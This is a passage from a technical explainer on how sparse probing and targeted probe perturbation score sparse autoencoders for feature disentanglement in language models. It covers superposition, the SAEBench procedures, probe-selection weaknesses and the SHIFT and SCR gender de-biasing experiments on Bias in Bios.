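# Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation as tests of feature disentanglement in language models

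## What would it mean for a model's features to be disentangled?

Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) are two tests of methods for separating a language model's internal activity into components. A language model computes with long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Since about 2023, researchers have relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to interpret these lists. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each component stands for something a person could name, such as French text, a city, or the fact that a biography is about a dentist. Sparse probing tests whether a handful of components can detect a concept that people have labelled in advance. TPP deletes the components associated with one concept, then checks whether a classifier for that concept loses accuracy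 while classifiers for other concepts stay accurate. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included both tests in *SAEBench*, a public evaluation suite that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the de facto standard for judging SAEs.

Both tests are meant to measure disentanglement, which roughly means that different concepts sit in different parts of a representation and can be adjusted separately. Our running example is Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by occupation that SAE researchers often use. The model has read the biographies but not the labels. We want to know where it represents "dentist" and whether that part is separate from the part that represents "nurse".

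### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE studies use, each activation has 2,304 entries.

It would be convenient if single units of the network each tracked a single concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that this happens sometimes but seems rare in large language models. They think of a concept as a direction in the space of activations instead, so that an activation $x$ is a weighted sum,

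$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. A sentence about a dentist in Lyon would add some of the dentist direction to some of the Lyon direction. This is a working hypothesis, and there are apparent exceptions: days of the week and months seem to lie on circles, which no single direction captures.

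A space with 2,304 dimensions can have at most 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, and this causes little interference because few concepts are present at once.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two numbers have to store three colours. Red is at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the three arrows are 120° apart. To read a colour back, we take the dot product of the stored vector with that colour's arrow and replace any negative result with zero. If only red is present, at strength 1, the three products are $1$,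 $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and zeroing the negatives gives exactly the right answer. If we add green at strength 0.3, red reads as 0.85 and green as $-0.2$, which becomes zero, so the readout misses the green. This cross-talk between overlapping directions is called interference.

The problem is worse when all three colours are present. Red, green and blue at equal strength cancel to $(0,0)$, the same point as no colour at all. A dark red with strengths $(\tfrac13, 0, 0)$ lands on the same point as a salmon pink with strengths $(1, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$, so no readout could tell them apart. If at most two colours occur together, each point has only one possible reading, although the crude dot-product readout will sometimes fail to recover it. Recovering the strengths therefore depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained small networks to represent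 five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones, no longer all at right angles.

### The sparse autoencoder

To undo the packing one needs the directions, and in a real model nobody knows them. An SAE estimates them from a large pile of activations. In its basic form it consists of two steps:

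$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\, x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\, z + b_D$$

The encoder first turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, whose entries are called latents. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either inactive (zero) or active (positive). The decoder then multiplies each latent by its own direction (a column of $W_D$) and adds the results to produce $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the activation. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents for SAEBench. The largest has about 28 latents for every dimension of a Gemma-2-2B activation.

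Training adjusts both steps to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, training would not favor a few meaningful directions over any other mixture that adds up to $x$. Designers mostly care about how many latents fire, which is usually measured by L0, the average number of active latents per token. A lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Values between 20 and 200 are typical, so perhaps 80 of 65,000 latents are active on a given token. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest latents instead.

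SAE training uses no labels. If an SAE learns a dentist latent, it does so because that latent helps it reconstruct activations efficiently, and it may not learn one at all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "latent" for the units of the dictionary and "feature" for whatever the model itself represents, since it is an open question whether the two coincide. A dictionary with 30 million latents is not evidence that the model has 30 million features.

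### Probes and held-out accuracy

When a concept has labels, a linear probe is a much more direct tool. It is a classifier that multiplies each entry of a vector by a learned weight, adds the results and an offset, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. To build one for dentists, we average the activations over the tokens of each biography to get one vector per biography, then fit the weights on biographies labeled with the person's occupation.

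A probe with 2,304 weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples, so the relevant measure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on biographies not used in the fitting. Held-out accuracy still needs a baseline. If one biography in five belongs to a dentist, a probe that always answers "no" is right 80 percent of the time.

A good probe shows that information is readable from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input linearly readable. A probe on activations also doesn't test a dictionary, because it can draw a little on all 2,304 entries of the activation vector at once. Sparse probing tests the dictionary by letting the probe read only a few latents, while TPP deletes latents and measures the effect on the probe.

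### Completeness and isolation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TPP, distinguishes two senses of disentanglement. The correlational sense, which corresponds to detection, is whether the latents detect concepts that people can interpret. The causal sense, which corresponds to deletion, is whether one can use the latents to change the model's behaviour in a targeted way. SAEBench then names two properties that a disentangled dictionary should have. Completeness means that a small set of latents captures all of a concept. Isolation means that different concepts have different sets of latents. SAEBench introduces these terms for its deletion tests, but they are just as useful for thinking about detection.

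Three imaginary dictionaries for the biographies show how the properties come apart.

In the first dictionary, each profession has its own latent. The dentist latent fires on all dentists and nobody else. That latent alone is enough to identify the dentists, and setting it to zero (zero ablation) ruins the dentist probe but doesn't affect the nurse probe. This dictionary is both complete and isolated.

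The second dictionary spreads "dentist" over ten latents: one for orthodontists, one for people who went to dental school in Texas, and so on, each firing on a different tenth of the dentists. Suppose half of the test biographies belong to dentists. A detector that reads only one of the ten latents finds a tenth of the dentists and scores 55 percent, where guessing would score 50. A detector that reads all ten scores 100. Removing one latent likewise leaves nine tenths of the dentists recognisable. Isolation is perfect, because all ten latents fire only on dentists. Completeness depends on how many latents count as "a small set", which is a setting of the test with no natural value.

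In the third dictionary, dentists and nurses share a strong latent for clinical work, and some weaker latents distinguish them. In a test set where half the biographies are of dentists, a tenth are of nurses and the rest are of people in other professions, such as professors and lawyers, a dentist detector that uses only the shared latent misclassifies the nurses but no one else, so it scores 90 percent. But deleting that latent is likely to harm the nurse probe as well as the dentist probe. This is a failure of isolation, and it barely lowers the detection score because the test set has so few nurses.

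The third dictionary may not be a bad one. Dentists and nurses both do clinical work, and the model may well have a direction for it. If so, the SAE has found something real and scores lower because the labels group concepts differently. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in the TPP paper that their tests rest on hypotheses about which concepts an SAE should learn, and that the model may not use those concepts.

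### Why reconstruction and sparsity are not enough

Researchers use human labels despite that difficulty because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. For some years, in most work on SAEs, researchers settled for reconstruction error and L0, which need no such list, and called a new design an improvement if it reconstructed activations better at the same L0.

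Accurate reconstruction alone does not show that features are disentangled. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that re-expresses data along new perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it uses nearly all of its components on every token. A dictionary therefore also needs to be sparse. Even accurate reconstruction and sparsity together are not enough, as a thought experiment in the SAEBench paper shows. A dictionary of infinite width with an L0 of 1, meaning one active latent per token, could give every possible activation its own latent, whose direction is that activation. Reconstruction would be perfect, but the dictionary would be a lookup table. A thousand dentist biographies would activate a different latent at almost every token, and no latent would represent dentists in general.

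No one trains such a dictionary. Real SAEs have limited width, which forces them to reuse their latents, and this is presumably a large part of why many of those latents are interpretable. But the thought experiment shows that the objective itself does not require latents to be meaningful. Milder forms of the problem also occur in practice, because pressure for sparsity can favor splitting a broad concept into narrow ones, or leaving a general latent inactive whenever a more specific one fires.

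Experiments on synthetic data, where the true directions are known, also show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance while getting nearly all of the directions wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Korznikov and colleagues that trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on sparse mixtures of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Two widely used designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, accounted for about 67 percent of the variance but found only 3 of the directions, where a direction counts as found if some latent's direction has a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it. This result has limited generality, because another design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions in the same setting, and random directions lack the structure of real concepts. Models trained on chess and Othello games provide a less artificial test, because the state of the board gives some known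 features to check a dictionary against. In these models, going from 4,096 to 8,192 latents improved how well dictionaries captured the board, but the label-free measures did not distinguish the two sizes.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude in SAEBench that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction is necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

Researchers who worked on disentangled representations of images before SAEs faced much the same obstacle. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, scored disentanglement (whether each variable captures at most one underlying factor) and completeness (whether a single variable captures each factor). Their completeness is stricter than the SAEBench kind, which allows a small set of variables. The scoring requires known factors, which they had because they rendered the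 images themselves, producing 200,000 pictures of a teapot with chosen angles and colours. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, then proved that no method can be sure of finding the factors from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the method and the data, because any set of independent factors has infinitely many thoroughly scrambled versions that would produce identical data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without the true labels.

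Researchers can render images of a teapot with known values for factors such as color and orientation, but they can't generate text from known values of a language model's concepts. The closest available substitute is text that people have already labeled by profession, topic or language, which covers only the concepts someone thought to label.

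## How does sparse probing score a dictionary?

A dictionary's sparse probing score is the held-out accuracy of probes that use only k of its latents, averaged over many concepts. If one latent out of 16,000 is enough to identify biographies of dentists, the SAE probably represents "dentist" in that single latent.

The score depends on several small decisions, such as which k latents the probe gets, how a 100-token text becomes a single vector, and which texts serve as negative examples. Researchers made some of these decisions for a different purpose, before anyone used sparse probing to score SAEs.

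### From neurons to latents

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to study single neurons in language models. A neuron here is one unit of a multilayer perceptron, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron individually, which gives single neurons some chance of representing a concept. By contrast, one could rotate the activation vectors that SAEs usually decompose, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour essentially unchanged, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with one entry of these vectors.

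The study covered more than 100 concepts, including French text, Python code, the past tense and whether a named person is an athlete. It used seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A layer of the largest has 16,384 neurons, and there are about $10^{19}$ ways to choose five of them, which is too many to test. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared several shortcuts. The simplest ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between texts with the concept and texts without it. Another, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and repeats until k remain. They also used an exact method that can prove it has found the best set, but it is slow and practical only for small k. After choosing neurons by any of these methods, they fitted a new logistic regression, a standard linear probe that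 outputs a probability, to those neurons. They recommended using the difference in averages when speed matters most.

They mainly reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that have the concept) with recall (the share of texts with the concept that the probe flags). They also looked at precision and recall separately, because false positives and false negatives suggest different explanations. A neuron with high precision and low recall for French may represent something narrower, such as French nouns, while one with low precision and high recall may represent something broader or several unrelated things. SAEBench later adopted plain accuracy, which counts both kinds of error together.

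Probes limited to a few neurons detected some concepts poorly, such as whether a factual statement was true. Accuracy on that task kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90 percent. So a low score at small k doesn't mean the information is missing from the model.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied the idea to SAE latents at OpenAI. They collected 61 yes-or-no datasets and fixed k at 1. Instead of ranking latents by a shortcut, they fitted a separate logistic probe to every latent and kept the best result for each dataset:

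$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label (1 or 0), $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weight and offset, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The quantity in brackets is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. A lower loss is better, and always predicting a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69.

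Gao and colleagues took $z_i$ from before the step that sets most latents to zero. There, a latent is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus an offset, so this version tests whether any single encoder direction works as a linear probe, not whether the latent fires at the right times. They liked that the measure took little computation, but they considered its strong assumptions about which features are natural a major limitation. They also found it "quite noisy", a remark that Karvonen and colleagues quote when they report the narrow spread of their own scores.

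### The SAEBench procedure

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues returned to choosing latents by the difference in averages, and gave the probe one, two or five of them. The steps below use "dentist" as the concept.

1. Take a group of up to five classes, such as five professions. Each class in turn supplies the positive examples and the other classes supply the negatives. A group of five professions thus gives five yes-or-no tasks, one of which is "dentist or not".
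2. Sample 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts for the task, and cut each to 128 tokens.
3. Run the language model on the texts, record its activation for every token at the layer where the SAE belongs, and pass each activation through the SAE's encoder. Leave out padding and the special tokens that mark where a text begins and ends, because some SAEs never saw them in training.
4. Average each latent over the tokens of the text. This is called mean pooling, and it turns each biography into one vector with an entry for every latent.
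5. Using the training texts, find the k latents whose averages differ most between dentists and everyone else.
6. Fit a logistic regression that reads only those k entries.
7. Record the share of the 1,000 test texts that it classifies correctly.

Averaging these results across the datasets gives the dictionary a score for each k. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1, since someone interpreting a model would like each concept to have its own latent.

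The selection rule in step 5 computes a score for each latent $i$:

$$s_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} \bar z_{j,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} \bar z_{j,i} \,\right|$$

$T_1$ is the set of positive training texts, $T_0$ is the set of negative ones, and $\bar z_{j,i}$ is the average activation of latent $i$ over the tokens of text $j$. The rule keeps the k latents with the largest $s_i$. With the absolute value, the rule can select a latent that is active on the negatives, which can be just as informative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the best single latent for deciding whether a historical figure was male fires on references to women.

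The texts come from five sources:

| Source | What the probe has to recognise |
|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | The profession of the person in a short biography |
| Amazon Reviews | The product category, and separately whether the review is positive |
| Europarl | The language of a European Parliament document |
| GitHub | The programming language of a source file |
| AG News | The topic of a news article |

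Karvonen and colleagues derive 35 yes-or-no tasks from these. They limit each group to five classes so that every class makes up at least a fifth of its group, and they draw more than one group from a source where they need to. Chanin counts eight default groups. Two come from Amazon Reviews, and if Europarl, GitHub and AG News supply one each, the remaining three are groups of professions. That would give 15 professions, five product categories, one sentiment task, five languages, five programming languages and four news topics, which add up to 35.

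The tasks are far from independent, since the 15 profession tasks all use the same kind of short biography. Some sources also have quirks that a probe could exploit. Gurnee and colleagues warned that their Europarl texts were so similar in style and subject that a probe for a language might be detecting style or topic instead. For GitHub, they skipped the first 50 tokens of each file because many files open with a licence notice, which gives little indication of the programming language. SAEBench similarly drops the first 150 characters, which Karvonen and colleagues call a crude fix.

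### When the rule picks the wrong latent

The selection rule uses only the distance between a latent's averages in the two classes. It doesn't account for how much the latent varies within each class, which matters just as much for classification.

For example, latent A might average 0.9 on texts about dentists and 0.1 on texts about other people, with little variation within either group. Latent B might average 5.0 and 4.0 on the same groups, with wide variation within both. The differences in means are 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B, so at k = 1 the rule selects B.

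Suppose the values are roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for latent A and 1.5 for latent B, and half the texts are about dentists. A cutoff of 0.5 on latent A is eight standard deviations from either average, so it classifies almost every text correctly. The best cutoff on latent B, 4.5, is only a third of a standard deviation from each average and classifies about 63 percent of texts correctly. The dictionary gets latent B's score of 63, even though latent A identifies dentist texts almost perfectly.

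Dividing each difference by the latent's spread would fix this example, giving A a score of 16 and B a score of 0.67. Gao and colleagues' method would also choose A, because it fits a probe to every latent before selecting one. If k = 2 and A and B have the two largest differences, the SAEBench rule would select both, and the logistic regression would learn to rely on A. The error therefore matters most at k = 1, the setting that SAEBench emphasises.

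Raw size still matters because SAE training usually keeps every decoder direction at length one, so a latent's value is the amount of its direction that the SAE adds to the reconstruction. A large $s_i$ means the SAE adds much more (or much less) of that direction when the text is about a dentist. If the decoder lengths were free, doubling a latent's values and halving the length of its direction would raise its rank without changing the reconstruction.

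The rule also scores each latent separately, so it can select redundant latents when k is above 1. If two latents both fire strongly on orthodontists, it may select both and leave out a weaker latent that fires on the remaining dentists. Scoring latents as a set would account for this overlap.

Karvonen and colleagues justify this rule for choosing latents by citing Gurnee and colleagues, who found it about as good as more complex methods. But that comparison used neurons, and SAE latents are mostly zero and can differ greatly in how often and how strongly they fire. I expect the rule to be good enough for many concepts, but a low score at k = 1 could result from a poor choice of latent as well as from a poor dictionary.

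### The sae-probes version

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help people who train probes for practical purposes, and found that ordinary probes on activations usually did better. Although they didn't set out to build a benchmark, their datasets and code became sae-probes, a second version of sparse probing that SAEBench's maintainers added to the suite after publishing it.

| | Original SAEBench version | sae-probes |
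|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no tasks | 35 | 113 |
| Longest text | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What the probe reads | Latents averaged over all tokens | Latents at the last token |
| Training texts per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 in the standard setting |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with a tuned L1 penalty |
| Results reported | Accuracy | AUC, F1 and accuracy |

Kantamneni and colleagues use 113 tasks and credit 27 sources, while SAEBench uses 35 tasks from five sources. Their version therefore has about three times as many tasks as SAEBench. Chanin gives the difference in size as "113 vs 5", a ratio of more than twenty, but this compares the number of tasks in their version with the number of sources in SAEBench.

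The newer collection is much more varied, with tasks on spam, grammatical errors, logical entailment, medical abstracts, front-page headlines and the sports that athletes play. Some of its 113 tasks are closely related. For example, 21 involve recognising a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card", and three concern boroughs of New York. Seven come from SAEBench. More tasks should make the average steadier, but because some are so similar, their results are not all independent evidence about a dictionary.

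Both versions choose latents by the same difference in averages, so sae-probes also has the weakness described above. They differ in the probe that reads the latents. The L1 penalty works like the sparsity penalty in SAE training, but it applies to the probe's weights and discourages the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths and kept the one that worked best on texts held back from training. They used cross-validation, in which different parts of the data are held back in turn, only for 128 or fewer training examples. With more data, they held back a single 20 percent, though descriptions of sae-probes usually say the penalty was chosen by cross-validation.

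They used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to pick the penalty and to report most of their results. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on the probe's cutoff. At k = 1 the probe has only one weight, and shrinking that weight doesn't change the order of the texts unless it reaches zero, so the penalty can hardly affect AUC. Any advantage that sae-probes has at k = 1 probably comes from its larger set of tasks.

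The two versions give different scores for the same dictionary. Chanin ran both on an SAE with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Mean accuracies were close at k = 1 (75.6 percent on the original version and 76.3 on sae-probes) but further apart at k = 5 (87.1 and 80.6). A wider Gemma Scope SAE, with about 65,000 latents for the same layer of the same model, scored 72.2 percent at k = 1 on the original version, more than three points below the smaller SAE, but matched its 76.3 percent on sae-probes.

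A sae-probes score should also be reported with its k. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used 16 and 128, whereas Chanin reports 1, 2 and 5 alongside the same values for the original version. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the documentation for the packaged code, uses 1 and 16 in its example. The package also offers settings with scarce or imbalanced training data, but the documentation recommends the normal setting for scoring SAEs.

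Both versions run quickly. According to *SAE Bench*, the suite's software documentation, the original takes 15 minutes to set up and 3 minutes per SAE, while sae-probes takes 25 minutes to set up and 5 minutes per SAE. These times are for SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Setup includes computing the model's activations, which researchers can store and reuse for other SAEs. Scoring ten dictionaries would take about 45 minutes with the original and 75 minutes with sae-probes, whereas RAVEL, a test in the same suite that edits facts about cities and people, takes 45 minutes per SAE.

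### Pooling, class balance and layer

Averaging over tokens favours latents that stay active throughout a text. Suppose a dentist latent fires once in each 120-token dentist biography, on the word "dentist", with strength 12, and never fires on other biographies. It averages 0.1 on dentists and 0 on everyone else, a difference of 0.1. A broader latent for professional services that averages 0.5 on dentists and 0.3 on everyone else has a difference of 0.2, so the selection rule ranks it higher. Max pooling, which keeps each latent's highest value in the text, would give the dentist latent a difference of 12. Karvonen and colleagues tried both and kept the mean because it gave slightly higher accuracy across their tasks, many of which concern properties of a whole text, such as its language.

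Pooling can also make a narrow latent look broad. A latent for French nouns will fire somewhere in almost any French passage, so its average activation can identify French texts nearly as well as that of a latent for French in general. Gurnee and colleagues noted that averaged activations are not enough to distinguish these cases. As a result, a dictionary may look more complete than it is.

Reading only the last token avoids averaging, but it relies on the model having carried the information to the end of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the last token because most probing studies do, and because the whole text precedes it. This choice can make an incidental formatting difference look like a concept. In one of their datasets, where the task was to distinguish human-written text from ChatGPT's, a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on full stops and other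 punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often in a space.

A change in class balance, the share of positive examples, can lower F1 without changing accuracy or AUC. A probe that finds 80 percent of the texts about dentists and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others is 80 percent accurate whatever the mix. If half the texts are about dentists, that accuracy is far better than guessing, and F1 is 0.80. If only a tenth are, F1 falls to 0.44, and the probe is less accurate than always answering "no", which would be right 90 percent of the time. AUC is the same in both cases, which makes it easier to compare across tasks with different proportions of positives.

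In SAEBench, the baseline for guessing appears to be nearer 50 percent than 80 percent. Each class makes up at least a fifth of its group, so always guessing the larger class would score 80 percent if the test texts kept a ratio of one to four. But the four public SAEs that Chanin tested average between 70 and 78 percent at k = 1, and Karvonen and colleagues report an average of about 65 percent when the probe uses entries of the raw activation instead of latents. Averages that low suggest that the tasks are close to evenly balanced.

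The kind of negative example matters as well as the number. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians may use a neuron for anything political if the negatives are all names of other people, or a neuron for people in general if they are random words. The same holds for "dentist or not" in SAEBench, where the negatives come only from the other professions in the group. If the group has no nurses or doctors, the shared clinical latent described earlier would separate dentists from the negatives as well as a dentist latent would.

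Each SAE belongs to one layer of a model, and a concept may be concentrated at one layer and spread out at another. Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers tended to represent specific word combinations through several overlapping neurons, while middle layers had what looked like dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. SAEBench runs all its tasks on layers near the middle, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. An equally good SAE for a different layer could score lower because the model represents the test concepts less compactly there.

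Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of the larger Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes on activations performed best. Those probes can combine weak signals from thousands of entries, but a probe limited to a few latents needs the concept to be concentrated in them, so a different layer may well suit it better.

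## How does targeted probe perturbation work?

Unlike sparse probing, which only reads latents, targeted probe perturbation changes the model's activations. It subtracts what a few latents contribute to them, then measures which classifiers get worse. The method grew out of an experiment in which researchers deleted latents by hand to stop a classifier from relying on gender.

### Deleting gender by hand

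In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set out to repair a classifier whose training data contained a misleading shortcut. They built the training set from Bias in Bios biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. A classifier can separate these two groups by profession, gender or both, and the labels don't favour profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender does not predict profession in it.

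A linear classifier trained on Pythia-70M's activations got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time on the balanced set. Those answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time, counting "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female", so the classifier had mostly learned gender.

Their repair method is called sparse human-interpretable feature trimming (SHIFT). The researchers had SAEs for many places in the model, and they estimated how much setting each latent to zero would change the classifier's loss. They used gradients for these estimates because deleting each latent separately would have taken far too long. This identified 67 influential latents. The researchers then looked at the text on which each one fired and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote female-associated words in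 biographies of women, and set those to zero.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and further training on the biased set | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents removed, chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
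| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With SHIFT, gender accuracy came close to 50 percent, the level at which the answers no longer depend on gender. The researchers chose latents without using gender labels, yet SHIFT did as well on average as a procedure that used the labels, and better in the worst group. They could not try the same with neurons because they found essentially none interpretable enough to judge.

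It is less clear how much this shows about SAEs. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* criticizes the task as too simple, because deleting latents immediately after the embedding layer already removes the bias. The embedding layer only looks up a vector for each token, so latents there can represent words like "she" and "her" but no broader notion of gender. In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues had also found that deleting latents at the embedding alone raised profession accuracy from 59 to 86 percent, compared with 88 percent when they used SAEs at all 16 of the original locations. An SAE that had learned only individual words could therefore have passed this test.

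### Spurious correlation removal

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into spurious correlation removal (SCR), an automatic score for dictionaries. It requires texts with two yes-or-no labels, one for the concept a classifier should learn and one for a cue it should ignore. These labels are profession and gender in Bias in Bios, and product category and whether the review is positive in Amazon Reviews.

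For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use four pairs of professions (professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, attorney and teacher) and four pairs of product categories. For each pair they build a biased set, in which the cue always matches the concept, and a balanced set with all four combinations. They train a linear probe on the biased set and another probe to detect the cue itself. They then find the latents that matter most to the cue probe, set them to zero, and test the biased probe on the balanced set. The score is

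$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{direct}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the biased probe's accuracies on the intended concept before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{direct}}$ is the accuracy of a probe that learned that concept from its own labels. A score of 0 means that the deletion didn't help, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. On this scale, the result that Marks and colleagues got with SHIFT would be $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$, and the 55 neurons would score 0.44.

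SHIFT was attractive in practice because it didn't require knowing the shortcut in advance. SCR loses this advantage because it uses labels for the cue to choose latents. This hardly matters for comparing dictionaries, since the aim is to find out whether a small set of latents encodes gender, and labels are an easy way to find the candidates.

The biased probe must also learn some of both signals. If it uses no gender information from the start, deleting gender latents cannot correct anything. On the balanced set, any answer about a male professor or a female nurse is right about both profession and gender or wrong about both, while any answer about a male nurse or a female professor is right about exactly one. The two accuracies can therefore average at most 75 percent, so a probe with 95 percent accuracy on one can have at most 55 percent on the other.

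The dominant signal depends on the language model. In the 2024 paper, probes on Pythia-70M relied more on gender, while probes on the larger Gemma-2-2B relied more on profession. For professors and nurses, the Gemma probe was 86 percent accurate on profession and 64 percent on gender. Karvonen and colleagues therefore swapped the roles and deleted profession latents to improve gender classification, which reached 83 percent accuracy with the best SAE. When they trained the Gemma probe on large batches, it picked up so little of the gender signal that its gender accuracy fell below 55 percent. They switched to smaller batches and chose class pairs for which both accuracies reached at least 60 percent.

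### Why TPP needs only one set of labels

SCR needs two suitable labels for every text, which few datasets have, and enough examples of every combination of labels. Karvonen and colleagues designed TPP to avoid these requirements. It works with any dataset that assigns each text to one of several classes. The other classes serve as the second label. For example, deleting the dentist latents should make the dentist probe much less accurate but barely affect the attorney probe. Chanin later concluded that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs.

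SAEBench runs the test on five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories (toys and games, cell phones and accessories, industrial and scientific, musical instruments, and electronics). Of the five professions, only dentistry is in health care, so the test can fail to distinguish a general health care latent from a dentist latent, as sparse probing can.

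For each class, the test trains a linear probe to separate texts of that class from a random mix of the others. The probes use the model's activations rather than the SAE's latents, so the same probes work for every SAE trained on that layer. Reusing them also saves time. On the consumer graphics card that Karvonen and colleagues used, TPP took 5 minutes to set up and then 2 minutes per SAE, compared with 22 and 6 minutes for SCR.

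| Setting | Value in SAEBench |
|---|---|
| Training texts | 4,000 |
| Test texts | 1,000 |
| Longest text | 128 tokens |
| Texts per training batch | 16 |
| Passes over the training texts | 20 (5 in the 2024 paper) |
| Learning rate | 0.001 |
| L1 penalty on the probe's weights | 0.001 |
| Latents deleted (N) | 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 |

### Choosing the latents to delete

TPP gives each latent $i$ an attribution score for each class $c$:

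$$I(i, c) = (d_i \cdot p_c)\,(\bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-})$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p_c$ is the weight vector of the probe for class $c$. Their dot product is how much the probe's total rises per unit of the latent's activation. The second factor is the latent's average activation on texts of the class minus its average on other texts. A latent scores highly if it pushes the probe towards "yes" and is more active when "yes" is the right answer.

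Four invented latents show how this works for the dentist probe:

| Latent fires on | $d_i \cdot p_c$ | Average on dentists | Average on others | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Health care | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| The style of short biographies | 0.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Legal work | −0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

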